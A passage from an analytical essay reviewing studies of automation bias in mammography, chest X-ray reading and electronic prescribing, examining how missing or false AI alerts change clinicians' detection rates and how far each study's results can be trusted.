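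Alberdi and colleagues thought this dependence on CAD might be unavoidable with a tool that produced so many false marks. When Alberdi presented the work in Barcelona in 2008, a radiologist in the audience who regularly used CAD questioned the idea that a mark should not make a reader more suspicious of a spot. "That is exactly what CAD is for," he said, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*.

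His position implies that if a mark is a reason for more suspicion, its absence must be a reason for less, or the reader's probabilities don't add up. The official instructions did not allow for this. Alberdi and colleagues had conceded in 2005 that telling readers to disregard absent marks might be mistaken, and that readers might be psychologically unable to do it. They suggested a procedure to teach readers to give the absence roughly its proper weight. But that weight depends on how often the software misses cancers, which some readers judged poorly in the questionnaire.

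### How far to trust the comparison

The obvious weakness of the 2004 study is that it did not randomly assign readers to work with or without CAD. The researchers recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with CAD had more radiologists, 12 of 20 against six of 19, so weaker qualifications are unlikely to explain its lower score. But the groups could still have differed in how readily they recalled women.

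There is some sign of this in the results. The group with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including 9 points fewer of those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. That difference could be chance, but a correct mark should have helped. If it reflects an ordinary difference between the groups, the same difference may account for about 9 of the 25 points on the unmarked cancers and most of the 13 points on the wrongly marked ones. Subtracting those 9 points is a crude correction, and it may also remove some of the effect of CAD, if readers who expected help demanded stronger evidence on every film.

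An American study avoided the problem by testing the same people twice. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that Stephen Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, six months apart. Of the cancers that appeared within a year and that CAD left unmarked, the radiologists found 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. Their sensitivity on marked cancers barely changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%. The 7-point drop is much smaller than the 25-point drop in the British experiment, and it is probably the better guide to how CAD affected readers when nobody was trying to surprise them. The effect may be larger with newer software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a 2026 eye-tracking study from Nottingham found a 32-point drop on cancers that the AI missed.

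At least one earlier study had reported such an effect in radiology, although Alberdi and colleagues believed in 2004 that nobody had. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), seven radiologists read mammograms with marks of varying quality. When the marks caught fewer cancers and included more false alarms, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. The British study added many more readers and films with no marks at all.

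Another objection is that the test set was nothing like real screening, since half the women had cancer and the software missed two thirds of the cancers. Both groups read the same films, so the number of cancers alone cannot explain the gap between them. It could well have affected the size of the gap, as could the switch from software that readers knew to be sensitive to software that wasn't. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledged that the readers' expectations may have shaped how they treated the unmarked cancers. The study therefore shows that absent marks can mislead experienced readers, but it is a poor guide to how many cancers clinics miss for that reason.

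Relying on an absent mark is also not clearly a mistake overall. In the new set, the average reader with CAD recalled about two fewer of the nine unmarked cancers than an unaided reader, and one fewer healthy woman, which is a very bad trade-off. The balance looks different where cancer is rare. Suppose 10,000 women are screened, 60 of them with cancer, and CAD leaves 10% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy films unmarked, roughly as in the trial. If readers changed their behaviour as much as in the 2004 study, they would miss one or two more cancers and recall about 120 fewer healthy women.

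The second number is surely too high, because readers in these tests recalled healthy women far more often than they would at work. Still, even a tenth of it would mean avoiding eight unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer missed. People might disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable.

### Weaker and stronger readers

The average result of the British trial may have hidden differences between readers as well as between films. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data using two measures from the sessions without CAD. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it. A reader's skill was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and someone who is always right scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

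The researchers fitted two regression models, one for sessions with CAD and one for sessions without it. Each model estimated the chance that a reader would recall a cancer, given the reader's skill and the cancer's difficulty. The difference between the two estimates was the effect of CAD. It was positive for some combinations of reader and cancer and negative for others, so the researchers used this pattern to divide the readers and cancers into groups, then checked the raw decisions.

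With CAD, sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) among the 44 less skilled readers, or less than one extra cancer detected per reader. Sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) among the six most skilled readers, or about two more cancers missed per reader. CAD correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones.

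There is only thin evidence that the best readers had the most to lose from false reassurance, although this would make sense because they were the ones finding the cancers that CAD missed. The loss amounts to about 13 cancers across about 90 pairs of decisions by six people. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay, which makes the confidence intervals look more precise than they are.

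Picking the best readers by their scores without CAD creates a further problem. Some of them will have been lucky in those sessions and would be likely to do worse in a second set, with or without software. The results are consistent with this effect, known as regression to the mean. The six recalled 40% of the harder cancers without CAD, and a drop of 14.5 points takes them to about 26%, close to the 29% that the other 44 readers managed unaided.

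Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was not a serious concern, because skill and sensitivity without CAD had no statistically significant correlation. But the p-value was 0.08, which is weak grounds for ruling out a correlation. To avoid this bias, the 2008 analysis scored readers on their sessions with and without CAD combined, and it still estimated that CAD made the top 10% to 20% of readers worse at recognising moderately difficult signs of cancer.

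But CAD had marked those signs correctly. In the 2013 models too, the largest estimated loss for a highly skilled reader was on correctly marked cancers. The researchers also checked the raw decisions on wrongly marked or unmarked cancers separately and found no significant effect. False reassurance cannot explain a loss on cancers that the software marked. Alberdi and colleagues suggested in 2008 that the marks may distract the best readers, or that these readers see so many false marks that they come to discount a borderline spot because it is marked.

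## The 2026 Nottingham eye-tracking study

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues knew which women their readers recalled, but not where the readers looked. A University of Nottingham team has since run a similar experiment with current AI and an eye tracker, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract of the study, describes 10 readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit's program, which put a prompt on any spot it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

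The researchers chose the cases so that the program would often be wrong. Forty of the women had cancer. The program marked 26 of these cancers correctly and missed 14 (35%), compared with 10% missed at the same threshold in the Korean trial. It also put prompts on the films of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers found to five or six. On the 14 healthy women with prompts, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women correctly passed to five or six. AuntMinnie reports p-values of 0.002 and 0.004, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. The same people read the films both times, which also rules out a difference between two groups of readers, a problem that may have inflated the 2004 result.

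### What the eye tracker recorded

On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.47 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) per second without AI and 0.44 with it. Fixations also shortened with AI, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, on what the abstract by Taib and colleagues describes as the healthy women with prompts, though AuntMinnie reports this result for the missed cancers. The abstract is probably right, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as interpreting the finding as "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive prompts.

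The researchers concluded that readers overlooked the missed cancers because they searched less and paused less often. Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" of the fall in sensitivity. That is hard to believe because the change in fixation rate was so small. The rate fell by 6%, or about one fixation in half a minute of reading, while the median reader's tally of these cancers fell by 45%. If the chance of finding a cancer were proportional to the number of fixations, a 6% cut would reduce a tally of 10 by about half a cancer, but the median reader's fall was equivalent to losing four or five.

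Readers may also have spent less time on each film, which a rate per second would not show. But even if they had spent a fifth less time, the total number of fixations would have fallen by only about a quarter. An average could still hide a few films on which a reader stopped just before reaching the cancer. Identifying those films would require data on whether the reader looked at the cancer itself, which a fixation rate for the whole case does not provide.

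The evidence for even this small change is weak. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean much when researchers have compared several types of case on more than one measure of gaze. According to the passages Hall quotes, gaze also changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which is odd because a reader who sees a film without prompts cannot know whether the AI has missed a cancer. If the lack of prompts made her search less, she should have searched less on healthy films without prompts too. There were only six of those, so the study could easily have missed that change.

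Or the readers may have lingered over a suspicious spot in the first round but moved on sooner in the second because the AI had not marked it. That would lower the fixation rate on missed cancers and leave it unchanged on healthy films with nothing to linger over. The change in gaze would then be a result of dismissing the spot, not the reason the reader missed it.

### Prompts in the wrong place and prompts with low scores

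Some of the 14 cancers the AI missed may have been on films with prompts in the wrong place. Hall quotes the researchers as writing that the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which could describe either a misplaced prompt or no prompt at all. In 2004 the gap between readers with and without CAD was only about half as large on films with misplaced prompts as on unmarked ones. Taib and colleagues do not say in their abstract how many of the 14 films had misplaced prompts. If many did, the 32-point drop partly measures distraction, and the drop on films without prompts could be larger or smaller.

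A prompt can also reassure a reader. AuntMinnie reproduces the mammogram of a healthy woman on which six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious spot without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had placed three prompts on her films, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Readers could have taken a score of 35 out of 100 to mean low suspicion. Or they may have been reassured because the AI had not marked the spot that concerned them.

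This may help explain the rise in specificity. The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss false prompts, but ignoring every prompt would only have kept recalls of healthy women at the level without AI, and these readers recalled fewer. Something must have made them more willing to pass healthy women in the second round, possibly low scores.

### A general shift towards passing women

The readers may also have become more willing to pass everyone. They always read without AI first, so any change caused by reading the films a second time would look like an effect of the AI. They might have remembered some films, or decided that they had recalled too many women the first time. In that first round, the median reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women whose films would later show AI prompts.

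By a rough calculation, a general shift could explain about 20 of the 32 points by which sensitivity fell. The odds that a reader recalled one of those healthy women fell by a factor of about 2.4 between the rounds. If the odds of recalling a woman whose cancer the AI missed had fallen by the same factor, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to about 51%. The remaining 12 points would be specific to the cancers the AI missed. The general shift's share could be larger if the prompts on the healthy women held some readers back from passing them. It could be smaller if low scores on those prompts reassured readers, since the rise in specificity would then be an effect of the AI too.

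A Swedish experiment with the same company's program found a similar pattern. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists judge 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Two of them discussed each case that either had flagged. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In ordinary screening, the radiologists who originally read these mammograms had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%.

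Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and began to recall women more freely. In their view, the AI, whose threshold was set for ordinary screening, then moved the radiologists back towards its own balance of misses and false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this from over-reliance on wrong AI results, which would increase both kinds of mistake. In Nottingham, too, readers with AI missed more cancers but recalled fewer healthy women. The threshold in the Swedish study was 40, so the healthy woman in AuntMinnie's example, whose highest score was 35, would have counted as negative despite her three prompts.

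If this is what happened in Nottingham, the AI's effect in the study was smaller than it would be in the clinic only if radiologists recall women as freely in the clinic as they did in the study, and they do not. A reader who already passes about 98% of healthy women has much less room to become more reluctant to recall. Some of the cancers that the Nottingham readers found without AI may be ones they would have passed at work, with or without software.

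But with a shift of this kind, readers still miss cancers. Each Swedish case had two readers. One changed from flagging to passing 66 times, and in 25 of those cases the woman had cancer. The other did so 102 times, and 32 of those women had cancer. Nearly all the changes were on cases that the radiologist had first rated 3 on a scale of suspicion from 1 to 5. Because the radiologist had already noticed something but wasn't sure of it, she seems more likely to have dismissed a suspicion than to have cut her search short.

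### The Dutch readers who improved

A year before the Nottingham paper, *Radiology* published an eye-tracking study with a much more favourable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, without AI and then with Transpara. The radiologists' mean AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy woman, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity rose from 82% to 87% and specificity from 89% to 91%, but either change could be due to chance.

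The radiologists improved with AI while looking at less of the breast. The area within 2.5 degrees of their fixations covered 11.1% of the breast without AI and 9.5% with AI, and they spent a second longer with AI on the part that contained the cancer. When they used AI, they saw a risk category as soon as they opened a case, and could then press a button to show marks on suspicious spots. Gommers (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* includes the study, reports that they covered 7.5% of the breast before they pressed the button and 4.7% afterwards.

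The thesis also gives the results by risk category, which show how closely the radiologists followed the AI.

| AI risk category | Women with cancer | Healthy women | Cancers recalled, without and with AI | Healthy women recalled, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 47 | None to recall | 6% and 2% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 24 | 46% and 40% | 13% and 14% |
| Medium-high | 12 | 4 | 55% and 62% | 54% and 60% |
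| Very high | 59 | 0 | 90% and 96% | None to recall |

The AI did not rate any of the 75 women with cancer as low risk, so a radiologist who passed all 47 low-risk cases without looking would have been right every time. The study could therefore measure what readers gain from relying on a silent AI, but it had no cases in which doing so would have made them miss a cancer. Readers also saved time, as the average reading of a low-risk case fell from 25 seconds to 20. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that a low score had "likely reassured radiologists".

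The closest case to a missed cancer was a 50-year-old woman with a poorly defined mass, whom the AI rated as intermediate risk. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, and four did with it. She accounts for the whole fall in the intermediate row, since recalls of the other three women rose slightly. This is only one case, but the loss is about as large as the median loss in Nottingham.

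The Dutch radiologists also read without AI first, at least 52 days before they read with it. Their recalls fell mostly where the AI gave a low score and rose where it gave a high one, so a second reading doesn't always lead to fewer recalls. This supports the view that the Nottingham readers were responding to the AI, even on the healthy women with prompts, if many of those prompts had low scores.

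Gommers and colleagues also sorted the missed cancers by where the radiologists had looked. They counted a search error when the radiologist's gaze never rested on the area of the cancer, a recognition error when it rested there for up to a second, and a decision error when it stayed longer. Without AI, 13% of the 165 misses were search errors and 57% were decision errors. With AI, there were 115 misses, of which 9% were search errors and 71% were decision errors. These shares did not differ significantly, and the area counted as cancer included a margin around it, so the share of search errors may be too low. But in both sessions, experienced radiologists had apparently looked for more than a second at or near most of the cancers they missed.

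This fits an earlier study, cited in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, in which radiologists looked longer at places where they missed an abnormality than at places where they correctly detected one. So a reader can look at a cancer for a long time and still be unsure whether to recall the woman, and a missing prompt could lead her to decide against it. But AI doesn't always narrow the search. In a small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw the software's marks while they read took longer and looked over more of the lungs.

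### How both results can hold

The two experiments used different programs, but they differ mainly in how often the AI missed a cancer. The AI caught 65% of the cancers in the Nottingham set, so by the break-even formula from the first section, a 32-point drop on the cancers it missed would cancel a 17-point gain on those it caught. The Dutch radiologists gained about six points on the medium-high and very-high cases. If an AI catches 90% of cancers, a six-point gain on those and a 32-point drop on the rest would still raise overall sensitivity by about two points. These numbers come from different readers and programs, so they show only that the two results are compatible.

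A later experiment in Gommers's thesis found both effects with a single program. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, again half with cancer. The researchers had chosen the set to include many of Transpara's errors. An error was a mammogram with cancer that scored below 43 out of 100, and so was left unmarked, or one without cancer that scored 43 or more. On the cases the AI classified correctly, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.90 without AI to 0.97 with it. On its errors, their AUC fell from 0.38 to 0.23 or 0.21, depending on how the program displayed its results.

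Even without AI, the radiologists' AUC of 0.38 was worse than guessing. They found the healthy women in this group more suspicious than the women with cancer, as the AI had. The Nottingham readers had the same difficulty without AI, recalling 79% of the healthy women whose films the AI had marked and 71% of the women whose cancers it had missed. Many of the AI's errors were therefore on films that also misled people, and seeing its results made the radiologists more likely to share its errors. But the AUC combines missed cancers with false alarms, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the AI's silence. In most comparisons sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly, which suggests the AI affected the radiologists' suspicion ratings more clearly than their decisions to recall.

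Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the first Dutch study. Transpara alone had an AUC of 0.99, better than the radiologists achieved with its help. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Wolfe wrote in an editorial that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation". He noted that, with a suitable threshold, Transpara could have cleared half of the healthy women without missing a cancer. That is true of those 150 mammograms, but a Nottingham reader who trusted Lunit's program that much would have missed all 14 cancers. A radiologist at work cannot tell which of the two sets her next mammogram resembles.

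### The advice on thresholds

Taib and colleagues recommend that companies design their programs and set their thresholds to avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. They add that this should not increase the number of prompts. In their study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds on films without prompts to 34 seconds on films with four or more. Films with many prompts probably have more to examine, so the prompts may have caused only part of that difference.

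The two recommendations conflict for any given program, because a lower threshold means more prompts. Meeting both would require a more accurate program. The evidence that false prompts do little harm is also weak, since the median reader with AI still recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women who had them. If readers take a low score as reassurance, lowering the threshold may not help much. A cancer that scored 8 would gain a prompt if the threshold fell to 5, but the reader would still see the low score beside it.

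Two editorials accompanied the Nottingham paper. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that experienced radiologists who are used to a good program may not notice when an update makes it worse, and she called for regular local checks of its accuracy. Her worry is reasonable, but habit is unlikely to explain the Nottingham result, because the readers had limited exposure to AI, which Taib and colleagues list as a weakness of the study. Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Harvard Medical School wrote that researchers should study how readers' behaviour changes as they gain experience with AI.

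## Chest X-rays and mammograms that the AI calls normal

In most of the mammography experiments so far, the software indicated that it had found nothing only by leaving the image unmarked. Other programs give a result for every image and label those without findings "normal". Readers might find this label harder to disregard than an unmarked image, or it might remind them that there is a result they can disagree with.

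### Four cancers labelled "Normal"

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested how false AI labels affected six radiologists at a Rhode Island hospital. Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud over a video call.

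One of the researchers had chosen all the labels and kept them the same throughout, but the radiologists believed they were testing a new AI program each time. Seventy-eight labels were correct, four marked a cancer as normal, and eight marked a patient without cancer as abnormal. The six radiologists also co-wrote the paper, but learned its real purpose only afterwards. One had guessed that the experimenter was interested in their behaviour, so the analysis covers only the other five.

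| Session | Missed, of the four cancers labelled normal | Sent for CT, of the eight patients wrongly labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box on abnormal cases | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Each percentage for missed cancers is based on only 20 decisions, because five readers each judged four cancers. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so the counts are approximate, but they amount to at most one miss without AI and four to seven with it. All three increases were statistically significant.

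In Bernstein's small experiment, readers missed more cancers and also sent more patients without cancer for scans. Following the labels can explain both changes. A general shift in willingness to order scans may explain much of the Nottingham result, but it can't explain both changes here, because it would increase one kind of error and reduce the other.

The four cancers were easy to see, since the radiologists missed almost none of them without AI. Bernstein and colleagues had put the wrong labels on cases that readers were likely to get right, because a label cannot mislead readers about a cancer they would have missed anyway. They think this made the effect smaller than it would be in practice, where a false label would more often fall on a cancer the reader was unsure about. But in practice, radiologists also find a smaller share of the cancers that the AI misses. In the Norwegian and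 Danish screening data, they had found only 15% to 31% of those breast cancers, so false reassurance there could make them miss at most that share.

The AI labelled 41 of the 45 cancers correctly, so by the break-even formula a gain of three percentage points on those would make up for a 30-point loss on the other four. Bernstein and colleagues report that readers were more accurate with AI when its label was correct, and the readers may well have found more cancers overall. Still, about one in ten of the X-rays labelled normal showed cancer. The radiologists could not have known this, because the researchers told them only that each program had an AUC above 0.85, which doesn't show how often a "Normal" label is wrong.

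### The box and the record

The box appeared only on X-rays labelled abnormal. A case labelled normal looked the same in every session with AI, so if the box reduced misses on those cases, it must have changed how the radiologists approached them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the box saved effort. A radiologist who sees only the word "Abnormal" has to search both lungs for what the AI found, but a box shows her where to look. She may then be less tired and have more attention left for the X-rays labelled normal.

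Boxes could also have made radiologists more sceptical of all the AI's labels, including the normal ones, by showing them when it had marked nothing much. But then they should also have rejected more of the false alarms, and the fall in those from 86.0% to 80.5% could have been due to chance.

Another possible explanation is that the session with boxes always came last. By then the radiologists were reading the films for the fourth time, and they may have recognised some of the cancers. The researchers had a good reason for this order, since boxes in an earlier session would have given away the locations for later ones, but it means they can't separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of practice. The difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is also just two or three decisions out of 20, with a p-value of 0.04, so I would not redesign a product on this evidence.

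The evidence that deleting the AI's result helps is even weaker. Misses fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Only the fall in false alarms, from 86.0% to 80.5%, was significant (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI on the record, partly because of legal liability. The readers faced no liability in the experiment, so a permanent record may have a larger effect in practice.

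### False reassurance and false alarms

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, on which 1 and 2 mean nothing suspicious, 3 means probably benign, and 4 and 5 mean suspicious or worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

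| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mattered mainly when the AI was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of 10 and their own skill at two.

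*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because the same readers saw both right and wrong suggestions. But the right and wrong suggestions appeared on different mammograms, and the readers never read any without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade, accuracy would have been lower on them even with correct suggestions. The readers also had to match the exact category, so a 4 in place of a 5 counted as an error even though both mean the finding is suspicious.

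Only a category that is too low gives false reassurance. But the effect of experience that Dratsch and colleagues highlight in their abstract is that inexperienced readers followed categories that were too high much more than the other readers did. A related experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested errors in both directions. In it, 92 radiologists graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, with a supposed AI suggestion available for each breast. Four of the 30 suggestions were too low and four were too high. The radiologists' own grades were also too low 73% of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when it was too high.

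Each percentage rests on only four breasts, so the difference is weak evidence that false reassurance is more persuasive than a false alarm. For one of the four suggestions that were too high, the researchers note that the radiologists' decisions did not reflect the AI's error. If 13% of the radiologists followed that suggestion and 73% followed the other three, the average would be 58%, so a single mammogram could account for the whole difference. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the difference was slightly in the other direction, as readers followed 70% of the AI's false negatives and 76% of its false positives. Some of those readers would have made the same mistakes alone, since their AUC without AI was only 0.69.

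Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested whether more information would help radiologists resist wrong suggestions. Some could open a heatmap of the areas that had supposedly led to the suggestion, and some first watched a video about the limitations of AI. Neither made a significant difference to their errors. A heatmap serves much the same purpose as Bernstein's box, so this is another reason to doubt that the box caused the drop in misses.

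In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggested other safeguards, including showing how confident the AI is and making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability could backfire if, as Bernstein and colleagues fear, radiologists agree with the AI because that looks safer on the record.

### A stated "normal" compared with silence

The experiments with missing marks and the one with false labels used different films, but their results can be compared by taking the cancers that readers would have found unaided and calculating the share they overlooked when the software missed them.

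| Experiment | What readers saw when the software missed a cancer | Found without the software | Found with it | Share of findable cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British CAD study, 2004 | No mark | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| American CAD study | No mark | 37% | 30% | 20% |
| Nottingham, 2026 | No prompt on the cancer | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | "Normal" | 97% | 67% to 79% | 18% to 31% |

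Bernstein's readers did not lose the largest share of cancers, as they should have if the word "normal" were much more persuasive than a missing mark. But the cancers they were looking for were by far the easiest to see, so they had less doubt for a label to settle. On films as difficult as those in the 2004 study, a stated "normal" might do more harm than a missing mark did.

Some products provide both prompts and an overall score. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, even mammograms without prompts came with a score, so a very low score was rather like a stated verdict. With AI, the radiologists switched from flagging a woman to passing her 168 times, and from passing to flagging only six times. Part of this imbalance arose because they had flagged many more women than the AI did, so most of their disagreements with it were over women it had passed. They also read faster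 with AI, averaging 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test, although it compares a wrong verdict with an openly withheld one. The researchers asked 259 hospital clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or several of these at once. An AI scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. One group saw all the scores, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

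For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong score. Withholding the score recovered part of that loss. But clinicians who saw a message that the AI had deferred still left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had all ticked a box confirming they understood that the AI might or might not suspect a condition on which it deferred, so they had no good reason to find the message reassuring.

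Clinicians can apparently miss a disease more often with AI than without it, even when the AI shows no result for that disease. One possible reason is that the scores for other conditions stayed on the screen. A clinician who saw that pneumonia was likely might have accepted that as the explanation and given less thought to heart failure. Tiredness could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

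A deferral differs from silence because a silent detector has usually analyzed the image and found nothing above its threshold. To learn whether a stated "normal" is worse than silence, researchers would have to show the same readers the same AI-missed cancers with a "normal" label and with no alert, in random order.

### When the first reader is an AI

Reassurance can also come from another radiologist. In some forms of double reading, the second reader sees the first reader's marks. Sossavi and colleagues used this arrangement to compare AI and human first readers. Four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women, on which either the AI Breast-SlimView or one of five other radiologists had already boxed any suspicious spots. The study randomized whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which it was. When the first reader had missed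 a cancer, the second reader saw no box on it.

Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The gap seems to come from second readers rejecting cancers the AI had marked, rather than from trusting its silence more than a colleague's. The published rates imply that second readers missed about 29 cancers in 196 cancer readings after the AI, and about 16 in 172 after a radiologist. In 13 of the 29, the AI had boxed the cancer and the second reader rejected the box. That leaves about 16 cancers in each group that both readers missed, or 8% of the cancer readings after the AI and 9% after a radiologist.

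The second readers never rejected a correct box from a radiologist. If they had also accepted the 13 correct AI boxes that they rejected, sensitivity after an AI first reading would have been about 92%. Prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain the rejections, because in six of the 13 cases the readers did not know who had drawn the box. They may have been weary of false alarms, since 304 of the 420 spots that the AI boxed were not cancer. The gap in sensitivity could also be entirely due to chance, because it is based on so few cancers.

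In 20 of the 52 readings in which the first reader missed a cancer, the second reader caught it, but the published figures don't settle how those 20 divide between AI and human first readers. Sossavi and colleagues list eight of the 95 cancers as missed by the AI, or 8%, but they also give its sensitivity as 83.6%, which means it missed 16%. If 8% is right, the second readers caught almost none of the AI's misses and more than half of the radiologists'. If 16% is right, they caught about half of the AI's misses and only a fifth of the radiologists'. These two possibilities have opposite implications for whether radiologists trust an AI's silence too much.

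The paper's main finding about behaviour doesn't resolve this. Second readers were more likely to overturn a mistake by the AI than an equivalent one by a radiologist, and they corrected more mistakes when they knew who had read first. But 193 of the 213 mistakes they corrected were false alarms, and being good at dismissing the AI's false alarms doesn't necessarily make readers better at searching where it has marked nothing.

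Radiologists do sometimes overrule a false "normal". Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed staff at Glasgow hospitals before and after the introduction of qXR, a program that flags chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer for urgent reporting. The radiologists became comfortable disagreeing with it, though they worried that less experienced colleagues would not. One had found several cancers that the program missed, and had occasionally seen a sizeable lung nodule on an X-ray that it had labelled normal. These interviews can reveal only the misses that somebody noticed, because a radiologist who had accepted a false "normal" would probably not know it.

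## Missing alerts in prescribing and sepsis monitoring

A doctor who is unsure about a prescription can usually look up the drug before deciding, whereas a radiologist who is unsure about a spot on an image often has no way to settle the question first. Prescribing software warns of many dangerous orders, such as two drugs that interact, but it doesn't catch them all. If doctors also miss more errors when this software fails to warn them, the ambiguity of medical images can't be the only cause.

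### Drug errors without a warning

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each work through nine patient scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario gave a list of requested drugs to prescribe from, including one that was clearly unsafe for that patient.

In three scenarios, the software warned of the unsafe drug. In three others, it missed the unsafe drug and gave a false alert about a safe one instead. The remaining three had no software checks, and the researchers advised students to use the built-in drug reference. They also told students to always check the reference because the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong.

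| Software | Missed the unsafe drug | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| No alert on the unsafe drug, false alert on a safe one | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students, who could have looked up the answers, found 51% of the errors without the software and 22% when it failed to warn them. They therefore missed 56% of the errors they would otherwise have found, close to the 54% of cancers missed in the 2004 British study.

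But every scenario with a missing alert also had a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false alert might have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking, as a reader might after seeing a prompt in the wrong place on a film. We can't tell from this experiment how students would have done if the software had raised no alert at all.

The software could still reduce the total number of prescribing errors missed. A correct alert cut misses by 41 percentage points and a missing alert raised them by 29, so by the break-even formula, the software would need to warn of more than about 41% of these errors. Experienced doctors probably catch more errors unaided and would gain less from the alerts.

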